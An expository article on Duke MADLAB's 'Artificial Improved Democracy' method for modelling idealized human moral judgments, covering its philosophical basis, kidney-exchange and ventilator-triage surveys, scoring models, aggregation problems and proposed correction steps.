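# Duke MADLAB's method of predicting idealized human moral judgments for AI systems

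## The lab and the philosophy behind the method

The Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB) at Duke University has proposed a way to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems a model of human moral judgment. Researchers ask people which facts about a case should affect a moral decision, then show them cases in which those facts favor different options. They use the answers to train a computer model of how each person weighs the facts. They then adjust the model so that it predicts the judgment the same person would make if informed, rational and impartial. Their main test case is choosing who receives a donated kidney. They call the method Artificial Improved Democracy (AID) because it starts from surveys of the public, corrects common errors in the answers, and runs as a computer program.

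In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg motivate the proposal with a story that a transplant surgeon told them. A call woke him at 3 a.m. with news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had only a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because the organ would not stay viable for long. He was groggy, could not go through the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A hospital ethics committee would do better, but not reliably. Its members rarely have time to study all the information, may listen to some colleagues more than to others with equally good points, and can fall into groupthink. Their values may also differ from those of the public that pays for the hospital.

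Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine the surgeon consulting an AI that has learned from his own judgments in hundreds of conflicts between patients. It predicts what he would say if he were not ignorant, confused or biased. If the prediction matches his choice, he can be more confident in it, and if not, he has a reason to stop and reflect, or to ask the ethics committee if there is time. The AI gives him a second opinion that is in a sense his own, but he still makes the decision.

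Sinnott-Armstrong directs MADLAB with Jana Schaich Borg. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *MADLAB* page, the lab's members study moral attitudes in general, including psychopathy, scrupulosity and free will, using methods that range from surveys to brain imaging. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, contributed the computational expertise. He co-wrote the lab's studies of preference elicitation (asking people questions to model what they prefer or judge right) and, with the two directors, the book *Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024). Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, worked with Sinnott-Armstrong on the philosophical case for the method.

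### Why intuitions need confirmation

Sinnott-Armstrong had argued against trusting quick moral verdicts well before the 2021 paper. In the book *Moral Skepticisms* (2006) and the chapter "Framing Moral Intuitions" (2008), he criticized moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else they believe. Intuitionism is attractive because it avoids an endless regress of justification. If every moral belief needed support from another belief, that belief would need support in turn. As Thomas (2008) explains in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, intuitionists stop the regress by denying that every belief needs such support.

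Sinnott-Armstrong replied that believers need independent confirmation when they are partial, as a surgeon is who likes one patient more than another. Believers also need it when others disagree and they have no reason to prefer their own judgment, when emotion clouds their thinking, when the circumstances tend to produce illusions, or when the belief comes from an unreliable or disreputable source.

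Confirmation matters because it changes what justifies a belief. Thomas gives the example of a driver whose hunches about Fords are unreliable because of advertising. She can still be justified in believing that her Ford will start if she has started it many times before, but her justification now comes from that evidence. Likewise, a moral belief that needs confirmation may well be justified, but by inference, so it is no longer an example of the non-inferentially justified moral beliefs that intuitionists say exist.

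The 2008 chapter concentrates on framing effects, in which the wording or order of questions changes people's answers although nothing relevant to the answer has changed. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out its argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then they need inferential confirmation to be justified.
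2. Where framing affects moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances people are not justified in their moral intuitions without inferential confirmation.

This argument doesn't require knowing the moral truth, because if a person gives contrary verdicts on two equivalent descriptions of a case, at least one verdict must be wrong. The best-known demonstration is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease that threatens 600 people. When they described a program as saving 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same program as letting 400 die, 22% preferred it.

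Demaree-Cotton leaves that experiment out of her count because asking which program people favor is different from asking what is morally right. She instead examines a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In their story, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda and knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles. The buyer, Kathy, asks him which year had the defect, and he lies. Participants rated his behavior in three versions, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half read the stranger version first, and half read the friend version first. Among those who started with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend.

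Demaree-Cotton interprets the gap as a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer, with the other 78% answering the same way in either order. Across the studies she collected, an average of about 80% of judgments stay the same under reframing. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had offered as clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton concludes that he has shown that framing affects intuitions, but not that it affects them enough to defeat their justification. She also expects everyday moral convictions to be more stable than judgments about strange dilemmas, though she grants that this needs testing.

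Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues answered with a meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021). They object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. Arithmetic supports their objection. The 22-point gap in the Mazda study is a net figure, since people who moved against the trend would have cancelled out others who moved with it. The study's two percentages are compatible with anything from 22% to 46% of people giving an answer that depends on the order. So at most 78% of people, and possibly as few as 54%, would have given the same answer in either order, and that answer could still be wrong.

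Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to find out who switches. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than one about moral intuitions in general.

The size of the effect is also evidence against a sweeping conclusion. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive wording (lives saved) with negative wording (lives lost). When different people saw each wording, the average difference was half a standard deviation. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects, the difference fell to 0.22 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) had already reported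 in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

Framing effects on their own therefore look too weak to discredit moral intuitions as a class. But MADLAB's method requires only that raw judgments contain errors regular enough to correct and serious enough to be worth correcting. McDonald and colleagues are surely right that how much unreliability is tolerable depends on the stakes. In their 2021 paper, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that people judge the same act differently when the order or wording changes, and even on different days. They want to model how order and wording affect these judgments, so that an AI can predict the judgment of someone who has seen both versions.

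Recruiting experts instead would probably not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not seem to reduce framing or order effects on the scenarios they tested. In an earlier experiment, which Demaree-Cotton tabulates, they found that 38% of ethicists with doctorates judged an act and an omission morally equal when the act came first, compared with 17% when the omission came first.

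Thomas suggests another remedy, which is to clarify the nonmoral facts. He argues that framing often works by changing what people believe about those facts, such as the likely consequences, so correcting these beliefs would remove the moral bias too. He meant this as a defense of intuitionism and offers his own experiment only as initial support, but he builds on a remark from *Moral Skepticisms* that informed and rational people would not have moral disagreements that arise solely from factual disagreements and conceptual confusions. The theory that MADLAB adopted is also based on the idea that we would judge better if we were better placed to judge.

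### The ideal observer

Ideal observer theorists approach moral questions by asking what a suitably qualified observer would approve or disapprove of. Roderick Firth gave the theory its standard modern form in the early 1950s. Firth's observer knows all the nonmoral facts and can imagine them vividly. The observer has no personal interest in the outcome and no passions directed at particular people. The observer also judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's account, to call an act wrong is to say that such an observer would disapprove of it, and the act's wrongness consists in that disapproval.

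Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use a less demanding version of the ideal observer. Their observers must be informed, rational and impartial, conditions they chose to address common sources of error. An informed observer avoids ignorance and forgetfulness, a rational one avoids confusion and distorting emotion, and an impartial one avoids bias and prejudice. Very roughly, they say, people are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Whether acts are of the same kind depends on their morally relevant features. An observer who condemned killing a bald person but not an otherwise similar person with hair would be arbitrary, while one who distinguished killing out of hatred from killing in self-defense would not. Philosophers have drawn up their own lists of relevant features, but MADLAB uses its kidney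 surveys to ask the public which ones matter morally.

They also disagree with Firth about how an ideal observer's disapproval relates to wrongness. They treat it as evidence that an act is wrong, but don't think it makes the act wrong. Ideal observers could be mistaken, and the two philosophers say they are not trying to build an AI that tells people what is really moral.

This modesty fits Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier skepticism. In *Moral Skepticisms* he argued that nobody can refute moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, without begging the question, and that beliefs are justified only relative to a set of alternatives. Graham (2007), in a review of the book, describes its example of a hospital ethics committee whose patient, dying of cancer, asks her doctor to kill her. If the members dismiss euthanasia without argument, they may be justified in choosing one of the remaining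 options over the others, but not over euthanasia. Graham finds this view too permissive, since any belief is justified relative to a weak enough set of alternatives. But relative justification may be enough for a tool that compares patient A with patient B.

### Whose standards?

A raw judgment is the one a person makes now, and an idealized judgment is the one the same person would make if informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg illustrate the difference with a 1972 case in which US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. The researchers Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this idea in 1976, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard it as confirmed.

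The lab argues that correcting people's moral judgments is not presumptuous, because most people already accept that these judgments should not rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. People accuse their opponents of these faults, even while they overlook them in themselves. So the correction helps people apply their own standards rather than imposing outside ones.

The two philosophers compare this with the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. A tired speaker makes mistakes in a language she knows well, and linguists can describe the language by what she knows and ignore her mistakes. On this analogy, human morality is the set of judgments people would make if nothing misled them.

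The analogy is useful but imperfect, because people dispute what counts as a moral slip, whereas a speaker usually recognizes her own slip when someone repeats it to her. Anger that looks excessive to one person looks to another like the proper response to cruelty, and calling it "excessive" is already a moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a good safeguard for correcting ignorance, which is to prefer the better-informed judgment when the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant. Bias is harder to correct without imposing an outside standard on some people. The vast majority of participants in the lab's early surveys agreed that race, gender and religion should not influence who gets a kidney, but the few who disagreed are still held to that standard. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the consensus as a reason to exclude those features, and add that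 there may be other reasons.

### Does the evidential reading escape the old objections?

The lab's method avoids one objection to Firth's ideal observer theory. Following Plato's *Euthyphro*, critics ask whether the observer disapproves of cruelty because it is wrong, or whether cruelty is wrong because the observer disapproves. Firth has to choose the second answer, which makes it hard to see what moral reason the observer could have for disapproving. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can say that cruelty is wrong regardless of the observer's disapproval, and that a well-placed judge is likely to recognize this.

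But their reason for trusting this evidence is that an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does, which could be true even if nobody knows. Removing recognized errors should improve a judgment, but how good the improved judgment is remains open.

Richard Brandt raised a different problem in the 1950s: two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. The theory would then contradict itself about the same act if their reactions constitute wrongness, but if the reactions are only evidence of wrongness, the evidence would simply conflict, as evidence often does. Conflicting evidence is still awkward for Sinnott-Armstrong, because he thinks unresolved disagreement is one of the things that create a need for confirmation, and no better-informed judge is left to provide it. MADLAB models each person separately, so such conflicts would at least be visible.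 Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that there are several competing ways to combine individual models into a group model, and that it is not clear which is best.

The strongest objection is one Sinnott-Armstrong has used himself against contractualists, who try to justify moral principles by what rational people would choose in ideal circumstances. Cook (2008), in a review of *Moral Skepticisms*, reports Sinnott-Armstrong's complaint that philosophers dispute how to describe those circumstances, and that moral views seem to shape the description. The same complaint applies to impartiality. Whether a surgeon may favor a patient he has treated for twenty years is a moral question, and a model that treats all such favor as bias has an answer built in. Calling the output evidence does not help, because the moral assumption is part of the definition of the observer. Appealing to people's own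 standards might help, since impartiality would then be a condition that the people surveyed accept themselves. Researchers can ask them whether they accept it, and in which cases.

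## The first kidney experiments, 2016 to 2022

Conitzer and MADLAB's two directors wanted a general way for AI systems to make moral decisions, so programmers would not have to write ad hoc rules for each application. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues proposed two approaches: extending game theory to cover moral reasons, and training a computer on people's judgments about moral dilemmas.

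Conitzer and colleagues illustrated the game theory approach with the trust game. The first player receives $100 and can hand back any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to the second player. The second player can then return any amount to the first. If both players care only about money, the second returns nothing, and the first, expecting this, hands back nothing. Real players usually give something, probably because many think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them. Conitzer and colleagues argued that adding altruism to each player's goals would not capture this, because whether an act is a betrayal depends on what the other player did earlier. They suggested solving games with methods that adjust what a player wants based on earlier moves.

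Critics of the machine learning approach had worried that a system trained on human judgments could never be morally better than the people who supplied them. Conitzer and colleagues replied that combining many people's views might cancel out individual mistakes. They left open whether an AI should follow one person or group, take a vote among models of many people, or use only the values that everyone shares.

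### How a kidney exchange works

The lab's kidney experiments followed the machine learning approach. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) extended a 2018 conference paper and used surveys run between fall 2016 and summer 2017. It dealt with kidney exchanges, where the donors are alive, unlike in the surgeon's 3 a.m. decision. An exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors, or three or four can form a longer cycle. Exchanges keep cycles short because all the operations must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after his own patient has received a kidney.

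Computers choose the cycles because there are too many possible combinations for people to search. The usual goal is to give kidneys to as many patients as possible, but several solutions can tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with only one of the others, so the other must go without a kidney. An ordinary algorithm picks between those two arbitrarily, and Freedman and colleagues wanted to use public moral judgments instead.

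The researchers used those judgments only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then picks, from the solutions that match that many, the one whose patients have the highest total score. It would never pass over two patients to save one with a higher score. The researchers had asked people to choose only between individual patients, not between groups of different sizes, so they had no data to justify matching fewer patients in order to favor those with higher scores.

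### Asking people what should count

To find the features, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant named four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought to ignore. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded those that the US exchange already used, such as medical compatibility.

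Participants named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. Health behaviors such as diet and drug use had 53 mentions in favor and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, but the researchers kept only the top three. They admit that age was favored unfairly because their instructions gave it as an example. They also note that the counts reflect what came to mind. Nine people said a criminal record ought to count, but more might have agreed if asked directly.

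The researchers then gave each feature two values, which produced eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people imagined having one kidney to give and chose who should get it in each of the 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total. The table shows how often they chose each profile across all its pairs, and the score the researchers calculated from the choices.

| Profile | Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen | Score |
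|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
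| 6 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against patients more than skin cancer did. Participants may have blamed the drinkers or expected a new kidney to help them less, and their choices are consistent with either explanation. Some participants probably also misjudged how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should have access to expert advice on that danger. Their scores therefore describe participants' raw judgments rather than idealized ones.

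### From choices to scores

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two profiles. If profile i has score pᵢ and profile j has score pⱼ, the model gives this probability that a participant chooses i:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

For profiles 1 and 3, the calculation is 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 0.81. The model predicts that 81% of participants would give the kidney to the healthy young light drinker over the one with skin cancer in remission. It predicts that 70% would choose profile 3 over profile 2. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could set the top score to 1.

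The scores reflect how consistently participants preferred one patient to another, not how strongly they preferred them or how much a patient's life is worth. Profile 1 scores more than four times as high as profile 3, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving a patient with profile 1 four times as important. If every participant slightly preferred one patient, the model would put the two scores as far apart as possible. The model also pools all the participants, so it describes the group rather than how any one person weighs the features. An adviser for a particular surgeon, of the kind Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagined, would need a model of that surgeon.

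### What the scores did in simulations

Freedman and colleagues tested the scores in a simulated exchange, with patients and donors modeled on the US pool where possible. Each day some pairs joined, others left, and an algorithm looked for matches. Half of the proposed matches failed, as many do in real exchanges. The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each, both with an ordinary algorithm and with one that used the scores to break ties.

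Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the one that used scores matched profile 1 nearly twice as often as profile 8. Nearly all of the scores' effect was on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal weights in the same order, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom one. The results hardly changed, so a survey would only need to get the order right, not the exact scores. This holds only when the scores are used just to break ties. If the algorithm could save fewer patients in order to save preferred ones, the size of the weights would matter a great deal.

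Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its scores in a real kidney exchange. The patient profiles included only two ages, 30 and 70, and the participants may not have represented the public. Leaving race out of the profiles stopped the algorithm from learning to use it directly, but the researchers accept that subtler bias could remain. People also contradict themselves and each other, so no model can match all their judgments.

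The group claims to have shown a workable middle way between programming a moral theory into a computer and letting it learn from examples alone. Freedman's 2017 honors thesis on the same project, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, had called the approach "bottom-up". By 2020 the group called it a hybrid, because people first supply a short list of relevant features and the computer then learns from choices described in those terms. This makes it easier to see which features drive a decision than in a system that learns from unstructured examples.

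### Letting people flip a coin

The kidney survey required people to choose a patient even when they would rather not. Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good. If so, forcing undecided people to choose should split their votes evenly. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could instead flip a coin.

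The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient would give the more popular patients 77% of the vote, and ignoring the coin flips would give them 89%. In the group that had to choose a patient, they got 83%. The researchers rejected both ways of counting. However, their test appears to treat a person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

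If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the decisions that people would have left to a coin flip went to the more popular patient when they had to choose. Many of these people apparently leaned toward one patient but did not think the difference should decide who got the kidney. For one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, while 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues say they consistently saw this pattern when patients differed by a single drink. Forced choices may therefore be unfair to people who drink slightly more than others, since nearly everyone chooses against them over a difference that most people would leave to a coin flip.

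A larger study looked at why people flip. Two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs, and again only one group had the coin. This time the researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using half of the answers to build it and half to test it. Each model calculated a patient's value from the three features, and the models differed in when they predicted a coin flip:

- The two patients' values are close.
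- The values are far apart.
- Both patients have low values.
- Both patients have high values.
- Neither patient is clearly better on every feature.

Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, the "close values" model fitted best for 29 and the "both high" model for 22. A small neural network fitted best for 30, but it had mostly memorized its training data and typically predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. No single explanation fitted everyone. One person may flip because the patients seem equal, and another because both seem too deserving to turn away. An AI that advises them needs to distinguish these reasons, because better information might settle the first person's doubt but not the second's.

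### Ventilators and the UK public

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the lab worked with ethicists at Oxford to ask who should get a ventilator when there are not enough. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues surveyed 525 UK residents in June 2020, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person listed features that should and should not count. The features most often listed as ones that should count were age (81%), general health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%). Race was the feature most often listed as one that should not count (56%).

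Later that year, another 505 people rated 30 features on a scale from −3, strongly against giving the patient a ventilator, to +3, strongly in favor. How often people mentioned a feature did not reliably show how much it mattered. Only 3% of the first group had mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the second counted it in a patient's favor, with an average rating of +1.98. Nearly everyone in the first group had mentioned age, but being older had an average rating of only +0.47, slightly in the patient's favor, and only 21% of the second group counted it against the patient. When people in the first survey explained why age should count, 64% of their explanations were medical, such as life expectancy, so many were probably using age as a stand-in for health.

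This casts doubt on how Freedman and colleagues chose their features. They dropped dependents because few people mentioned them, yet 57% of the UK participants counted having dependents in a patient's favor. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in country, resource and type of question. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who rates a feature as neutral might still act on it when forced to choose between two patients. Even so, asking people to rate a long list of features before cutting it to three would be safer.

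Some answers went against official guidance, which told doctors to maximize medical benefit. About 46% of participants thought that a history of violent crime should count against a patient, and 28% thought that a low chance of survival should count in a patient's favor. Chan and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should follow these views. They note that participants had no chance to discuss the issues or hear arguments first, and might have answered differently if they had.

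### Does the majority decide for everyone?

A system built from such surveys needs a way to combine the judgments of people who disagree. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues addressed this problem for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then averaged the weights across everyone.

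Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that this kind of averaging underrepresents minorities. They modeled a population of two groups, each with its own weights, and examined how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the smaller group wins less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they agree on one case in six.

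People who understand the system can make this worse by exaggerating. The majority can always overstate its weights by enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Their model is deliberately simple, and nobody has shown that survey participants exaggerate in this way. The result for honest answers holds even if they don't.

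Freedman and colleagues pooled choices instead of averaging weights, so this proof does not cover their method. But their tie-breaking rule is harsher on minority views in a simple case. The model predicts that 70% of participants would choose profile 3 over profile 2. When a patient with each profile ties for one place, the algorithm picks profile 3 every time, and the other 30% of participants never get the choice they prefer. Almost equal weights worked just as well, which confirms that the size of a majority hardly matters once it has fixed the order.

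The Duke group had partly anticipated the objection. Freedman and colleagues wrote that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons, other hospital staff and policymakers, but were unsure of the right mix. They noted that medical training does not obviously help anyone judge whether a patient's children should count. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, added that surveys could show where the values of doctors and administrators differ from those of patients and communities. They also proposed removing race or religion from a model if either turned out to affect people's choices.

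These are good answers to the complaint that online workers should not decide for everyone, and excluding race and religion protects some minorities from the worst outcomes. But they do not settle how to combine conflicting views. A panel of surgeons and patients can split 70 to 30 just as an online sample can, and the same rule would then always favor the majority. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) likewise question whether collecting people's preferences gives them a real part in designing a system.

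One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's view. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. McElfresh and colleagues built a group model that works this way, but they used it to predict votes, not to allocate kidneys fairly. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that economists have long found such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance. They suggest letting people debate their differences as well as vote on them, which none of the kidney surveys did.

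## The full method and its correction steps, 2020 to 2024

The kidney surveys recorded people's judgments, including their mistakes, and the lab's later publications deal with how to correct those mistakes. In their 2020 commentary, Skorburg and colleagues proposed only one correction, dropping a feature such as religion from the model if it affected people's choices even though they said it should not. The model would still contain errors from participants who were misinformed about drinking or overwhelmed by detail.

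A year later, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg added corrections for ignorance and confusion, and broadened the one for bias. The 2024 book *Moral AI and How We Get There* presents the approach to general readers. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education program at the University of Texas, the book still argues against building moral AI from principles alone or examples alone, and still uses kidney allocation as the main illustration of how to combine them.

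### Principles or examples

In a top-down approach, designers program general principles into a computer, which applies them to particular cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm. If a robot can stop an attacker only by injuring him, it will break that law whether or not it intervenes.

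Principles from philosophers have problems too. Consequentialists want whatever has the best results for everyone in the long run, but no computer has enough information to work out what that is. A machine programmed only to minimize suffering might also kill everyone, because that would end all suffering. Simple rules need less information, but an absolute ban on lying would forbid a lie that saves a friend from an assassin. Flexible duties, such as fidelity and justice, allow exceptions, but then the computer has to determine what justice requires and which duty takes priority. Ethics Unwrapped reports the book's example of a judge who cannot deny bail to prevent crimes without also harming the defendant's innocent family. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem is that someone has to choose the principles, and moral theorists disagree about them.

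A bottom-up designer starts from cases, so nobody has to choose a principle. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine 1,000 people who each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and then judge problems that others wrote. A computer learns to predict the verdicts from the wording, using 90% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. This approach needs an enormous amount of data because any word might matter, even "a" or "the". The computer also cannot give reasons that people would recognize as such, and a patient who is refused a kidney deserves an explanation. The book adds that some people may find the moral views in the training examples reprehensible.

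The complaint about data has not held up well. Schaich Borg cites Delphi, a 2021 system that learned from examples of people's moral judgments, in her talk slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*. Human raters found 92% of Delphi's answers acceptable. The complaint about missing reasons is stronger, and Schaich Borg says the lab is committed to models people can interpret.

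### The seven steps

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's alternative takes its categories from surveys and learns from choices how much each one weighs. They call it a hybrid, though they concede that "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate. For any area of morality, AID has seven steps:

1. Ask ordinary people or experts to describe moral problems in that area.
2. Ask them which features are morally relevant.
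3. Edit the features to make them clear and complete and to remove duplicates.
4. Construct scenarios in which the edited features conflict.
5. Ask which act is wrong in each conflict.
6. Extract a model for each individual.
7. Improve the model by applying it to new scenarios.

Editing the list of features gives the researchers some influence over the result. They may add features that ethicists have proposed, because people who spend a few minutes on a survey forget features they would have considered relevant. To limit their influence, the researchers ask new participants to check the edited list and sort it into relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count. Mental health, criminal records and dependents were controversial.

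The method uses conflicts because people seem better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight they give each one. The weights may also depend on one another. Many people would favor a patient for having five children, but perhaps not if the patient had been convicted of child abuse. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as features are added. The three features in the study by Freedman and colleagues gave 28 pairs of patients, while ten features with two values each would give 523,776. Researchers therefore have to pick the most informative pairs.

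In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral*, Sinnott-Armstrong described an early demonstration at a computer science conference. The team modeled each visitor's judgments and used the model to predict that visitor's choices. The predictions were better than chance, but not as accurate as the team had hoped.

### Correcting the models

The seven steps produce a model of raw judgments, which the researchers then correct. To reduce bias, they hide features such as race, religion and wealth from both the participants and the AI. Hidden features can still influence the model through proxies such as postcode, which often indicates race and income. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose checking whether otherwise similar Black and white patients have the same chance of receiving a kidney, and correcting the model if they do not. This check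 requires racial data, even though the model may not use it.

A model that isn't given race will treat two patients identically if all its inputs match, including postcode. To find a proxy for race, the researchers must therefore count patients as "otherwise alike" when they match on accepted features, such as urgency, even if their postcodes differ. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that computers cannot be biased if nobody enters the patient's race. In his paper with Skorburg, he is more careful and rightly says that some bias would probably remain.

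For ignorance, researchers can test what participants know, or give them no, some, moderate or much information and see whether their choices change. An invented example shows what the correction would do. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from a transplant and has 4 drinks a day. Patient B would gain 8 years and does not drink. One participant's model adds 0.3 for each year gained and subtracts 0.5 for each daily drink:

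Value of A = (0.3 × 12) − (0.5 × 4) = 1.6

Value of B = 0.3 × 8 = 2.4

A logistic model turns the gap between the values into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.6 − 2.4)) ≈ 0.31

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each patient's score set to e raised to the patient's value. It predicts that the participant would pick A 31% of the time. If she then learns that drinking harms a new kidney less than she had assumed, and her weight for each drink moves from −0.5 to −0.2, A's value rises to 2.8 and the predicted rate rises to 60%. A becomes the more likely choice once the weight rises above −0.3, where A's four drinks exactly cancel the four extra years.

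It is hard to know that this participant's weight would move to −0.2. Comparing an informed group with an uninformed one gives researchers the average shift, but as McDonald and colleagues objected about framing studies, a difference between groups does not show which people changed. Someone who expects drinkers to do badly after a transplant may change her weight a lot, while someone who blames them for their illness may not change it at all. A model of one person therefore needs evidence about that person, and the most direct way to get it is to inform her and ask again.

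Researchers can test for confusion with a different experiment, in which they show patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or show many patients at once. If a participant gives a feature great weight only when she sees more features or patients, the extra detail may have confused her, and the model can predict what she would say without it.

The planned correction for inconsistency has a similar limit. It models the effects of order and wording, and removes the average effect of order statistically. But a person who notices that she has contradicted herself might settle firmly on one of her two answers, and the adjustment cannot predict which one.

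Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections when they proposed them. They call their suggestions rough and far from conclusive, and claim only that researchers can in principle gather the information they need.

### Justice Marshall's hypothesis

As a precedent for correcting ignorance, the MADLAB researchers cite Justice Marshall's claim in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Marshall did not expect facts to change the minds of people who support it as retribution.

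Sarat and Vidmar tested this in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976). Clarke, Lambert and Whitt describe the experiment in *Executing the Innocent* (2001). The researchers gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One disputed the claim that executions deter crime. Another covered discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined the two, and a control essay was about something else. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read an essay about it, but most of them still did not oppose it. Those who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their minds.

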